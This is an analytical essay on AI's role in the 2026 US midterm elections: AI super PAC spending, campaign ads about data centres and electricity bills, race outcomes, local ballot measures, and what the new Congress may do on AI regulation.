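On 3 November 2026, seven weeks after Trump called the danger from AI a hoax, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Candidates talked about AI far more than in any earlier election, but few of their advertisements seem to have mentioned extinction. They mostly attacked data centres, rising electricity bills and politicians who did favours for technology companies.

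### Who paid

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs concerned with AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Most of the money came from two rival networks. The total was large for one industry but small for an American election. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) puts spending on political advertising at more than $11 billion.

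Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Koltai traced $125 million of its money to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's two founders, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. The network has one super PAC for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission. In July, Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks technology money in politics, counted $7.2 million that the network had spent supporting Democrats, $9.3 million supporting Republicans, $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans.

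The Public First network wants stronger safeguards, and it also has a super PAC for each party. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at its centre, and Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending that $40 million on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because paying lobbyists with Anthropic's money would leave more of the nonprofit's other donations for elections. Public First Action passed about $24 million to its super PACs and is not legally required to name its donors.

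Two newer groups also backed regulation. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending in mid-October. Later that month, Gold (2026) reported in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* that the group was entering Senate races with $2.5 million in advertisements against Republicans Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas. Guardrails Alliance opposed candidates from both parties whom Leading the Future supported (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*).

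By October Leading the Future was struggling to raise money. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the group received no new donations between July and September. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected, and an aide to the investor Ron Conway said Conway regretted giving. Meanwhile, some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were giving to the group's opponents.

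The existential-risk argument may have influenced the election most through donors like these. People who build AI have usually heard the argument many times, and many of them can afford to give a lot. Fear of catastrophe was probably not the only motive, because Anthropic would gain commercially from some of the rules that Public First supports.

### What the advertisements said

Many of these networks' advertisements did not mention AI. Texas Tribune (2026) found that most AI super PAC advertisements in the Texas primaries left it out, and Koltai found many more examples among over 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised Ben McAdams, a candidate in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", while its Republican arm called Chris Gober of Texas a "MAGA warrior".

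Public First's super PACs did the same thing in Texas, where their advertisements for a Republican and a Democrat did not mention AI. Voters could not tell from the advertisements that AI policy was at stake. Both networks wanted friendly members of Congress and used whatever message seemed likely to win the seat.

Candidates and parties brought up the subject much more often. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found advertisements about data centres, large technology companies or children's safety online in 136 races for Congress or governor. It found only two Democratic advertisements from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned Big Tech. Tech Oversight campaigns against the technology industry and wants Democrats to do the same, so its figures are worth comparing with NPR's analysis, *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026).

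| What was counted | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns with advertisements on these subjects, July–October (Tech Oversight) | 125 | 28 |
| Advertisements mentioning data centres, January–August (NPR) | 127 | 67 |
| Spending on those advertisements (NPR) | Over $21 million | Over $22 million |

Tech Oversight's figures make this look like a mainly Democratic subject, but NPR's figures show the two parties' supporters spending about the same. Part of the reason may be that Tech Oversight concentrated on candidates and prominent outside groups, and could easily have missed Republican groups. The two groups it names usually support Democrats. Democrats may also have taken up the subject more than Republicans did after August. By the end of October, the total for both parties had reached $173 million, according to *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and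 Thompson, 2026).

These counts cover subjects, not arguments, so they do not show how many advertisements mentioned jobs, children or extinction. Tech Oversight searched for terms such as "data center", "big tech" and "kids online", so it might have missed a candidate who warned only about superintelligence. It did find some warnings about AI's dangers, promises to protect children and complaints about AI being used to deny health care, but the most common themes were the cost of living and corruption. In Alaska, for example, the Democratic Senate candidate Mary Peltola blamed data centres for higher bills.

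NPR found Republicans and Democrats making much the same argument, that data centres get too many tax breaks and drive up electricity prices. The subject had also spread far beyond Congress. *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that more than 700 candidates had run digital advertisements about data centres by late September.

Data centres suited what Democrats were already saying. Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) found that the cost of living and taxes were the leading subjects of advertising in federal races. Its *Discussion of Government Ethics Peaks in 2026, Driven by Pro-Democratic Advertising* (2026) found that federal advertisements discussed government ethics more than in any earlier election cycle back to 2012. Candidates could use a data centre to talk about both prices and ethics, by saying that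 a rich company had got a tax break from its political friends while its neighbours paid more for electricity.

The party's national strategists chose the same theme. American law restricts how closely parties can coordinate with outside groups, so parties post their preferred messages on public web pages, often inside a red box, for those groups to copy. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee mentioned AI and data centres in its messages for almost half of the key battleground races. The committee concentrated on Republicans who had voted for a bill that gave data-centre developers "$80b in tax breaks".

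By contrast, one advertisement in Montana featured Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, warning that AI might cause human extinction. In Michigan, the Democratic Senate nominee Abdul El-Sayed also used the argument, but in a policy platform. He called for a ban on superintelligence and described AI as "the existential crisis of our time".

Tech Oversight argues that the popularity of anti-technology advertisements shows that they work, because campaigns poll and test a message before spending heavily on it. This is reasonable, although campaigns also copy each other, so a message can spread without good evidence behind it. If Tech Oversight is right, the same reasoning counts against warnings of extinction. Campaigns could have used those warnings and had every reason to find the most effective message, but they mostly chose to talk about electricity bills. However, they were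 trying to win votes for a candidate, and a message that does this badly might still persuade a senator to support a treaty.

### The races that AI groups tried to influence

The largest fight took place in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district. Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act and had Public First's support, lost to Micah Lasher. The two networks' spending on this primary was more than a quarter of all AI super PAC money in the election.

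The table shows that race and four from the general election. Spending and results come from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The vote shares are those reported the day after the election.

| Race | Leading the Future and allies | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
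| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | – | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | – | Flint lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

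Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Bores, but he lost to another supporter of AI regulation. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The spending may still have frightened state legislators who were thinking of writing a law like the RAISE Act, which is one reason to attack a candidate so publicly.

In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews attacked Graham over the help she received from the industry, calling her "Data Center Darline". The attack was about data centers and money, and didn't rely on any claim that AI was dangerous.

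The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that safety groups had "won big" and that South Carolina was the only competitive race Leading the Future had taken part in. Sataua's results do not support either claim well. Leading the Future also spent on the close races in Montana and Florida. In Florida, the two networks backed opposing candidates, and Leading the Future's candidate won.

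Party predicts these results much better than AI policy does. Every Republican in the table who faced a Democrat lost, whichever network was paying. Ricketts, the only Republican who won, faced an independent.

### Voting on data centres

Voters decided directly on AI's infrastructure in local ballot measures. More than 30 measures restricting data centres passed. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, counts 41 measures on data centres and says voters opposed the centres in all but one. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. Voters in Perry, Ohio, put conditions on companies seeking tax breaks for large data centres.

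These results are better evidence of opinion than the races for Congress, because voters did not have to choose a party. They are still not a representative sample of the country, because measures usually get on the ballot where people have already organised against a project. The 40 wins out of 41 therefore partly reflect where the votes took place.

The measures could slow AI development more than anything campaigners against extinction from AI have achieved so far. Hashim quotes Goldman Sachs as warning that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. This figure includes possible restrictions by new Democratic governors as well as the ballot measures. Companies might respond by building in other states or abroad.

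### What a win rate measures

After an election, super PACs often announce how many of their candidates won. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that this count can mislead because it includes candidates who were already favoured to win. Its example is Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that became a model for the AI groups. Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to the losing side.

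A group can get a high win rate without changing any results. Suppose it supports 90 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and 10 who each have an even chance. It should expect about 90 wins (90 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.5) even if its advertisements have no effect. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future put most of its later money into safe seats, including $200,000 for Nathaniel Moran, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

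Spending on safe seats can make sense as a way to gain the goodwill of people who will be in Congress whatever happens. Campaign finance specialists gave Sledge a different but compatible explanation: the groups had noticed how unpopular AI was and wanted to avoid attention.

A loss is just as hard to interpret as a win. Voters moved towards Democrats across the country, so Graham's loss doesn't show whether the industry's money helped him or the nickname hurt him. Similarly, many Democrats who attacked data centres won, but so did many who talked about something else.

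### Did AI change how people voted?

There are three main readings of the election. The first is that AI changed how people voted, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. Hashim and colleagues think AI played a small part by adding to wider worries about corruption, jobs and electricity bills. Industry-backed groups preferred a third reading, that people did not dislike AI enough to change their votes and that safety groups were taking credit for other people's victories.

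Too few voters put AI first to support a strong version of the first reading. Hashim and colleagues cite a New York Times/Siena poll in battleground states in which fewer than 1% named AI or data centres as the most important issue in deciding their vote. Even if AI had made all of those people switch from the Republican to the Democrat, the Democrat's lead would have grown by less than two percentage points, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. Andrews won South Carolina by 4.4 points, and the Democrats in the Montana and Florida races won by more.

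In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% called AI the country's most important problem. If all of them had switched from one party to the other, the margin would have moved by about six points, enough to decide close races. But many of them must have been planning to vote for the same party regardless of AI.

These calculations leave out voters who care about AI as part of another issue. Someone who blames a data centre for a $40 increase in their electricity bill would probably tell a pollster that their main issue is the cost of living. This second reading fits the advertisements best, since most presented AI as a cause of high prices or an example of corruption. Under this reading, AI's effect is hard to separate from the effect of prices, because Democrats would have campaigned on the cost of living even without data centres.

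Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that a small group of voters can matter if they feel strongly enough. In the Senate fight over gun control, a minority who voted on the issue defeated a majority who did not. Single-issue AI voters could have a similar effect, particularly in primaries, where fewer people vote. But the voters who have organised so far mainly oppose local data centres. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) judged that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. Hashim reached a similar view after the election, except for some local races and the ballot measures.

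A randomised advertising test would give a more reliable answer. A campaign could choose 60 similar towns and assign them at random to three groups. It would show one group Christiano's warning, show another an advertisement about electricity bills, and show the third nothing. Comparing the vote counts would also reveal whether a warning of extinction can win votes beyond those won by a complaint about electricity bills. A survey after the election could ask people what they remembered hearing about AI and whether it mattered to them, but voters are not very good at explaining their own choices.

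### What the new Congress may do

Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. The bill might set safety standards, make companies test their most powerful models and get approval for them, and override fewer state laws. Hashim thinks Democrats may also consider holding developers liable for harm even when they were not careless.

The size of the majority is the main reason for this forecast. On the morning after the election, Hashim projected that Democrats might hold 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. To override a Trump veto, they would need two-thirds of both houses, which means 11 Republican senators and at least 29 Republican representatives.

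It would therefore be much easier with Trump's signature. Hashim thinks the defeat could make him replace the advisers who steered him against regulation. Trump's Super Intelligence Force had shown small signs of movement before the vote. At its first meeting in October, it commissioned a report on AI's risks, including losing control of models, and ordered work on an incident-reporting system.

Members of Congress may also have less reason to fear the industry's money. Leading the Future lost the general election race on which it spent the most, and even Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. A super PAC's power depends partly on politicians believing that it can end their careers, and the result in South Carolina made that harder to believe.

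Some Democrats mentioned AI in their victory speeches, but the party has no agreed argument for regulating it. Greg Casar, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence with Bernie Sanders, promised before the election that a Democratic House would call AI executives in to testify. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that Anthropic was warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while planning the largest share offering in history, and worried that ordinary Americans would be left "holding the bag if the AI bubble bursts". She used the extinction warning as evidence of the company's bad behaviour, alongside the danger to people's savings.

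Many of the new members, however, won after advertisements about tax breaks and electricity bills. They could keep those promises by ending the tax breaks and making data centres pay more for power, but neither measure would make a powerful model safer. Tech Oversight warns that Democratic voters will resent a "light-touch" approach, but those voters may be satisfied with measures against Big Tech that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

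The campaign against corruption could still affect a bill on frontier models, especially the provision overriding state laws, which AI companies have requested for years. A Democrat who spent the autumn accusing Republicans of doing favours for technology companies will find it awkward to vote for that provision unless the federal rules are at least as strict as the state laws they replace.
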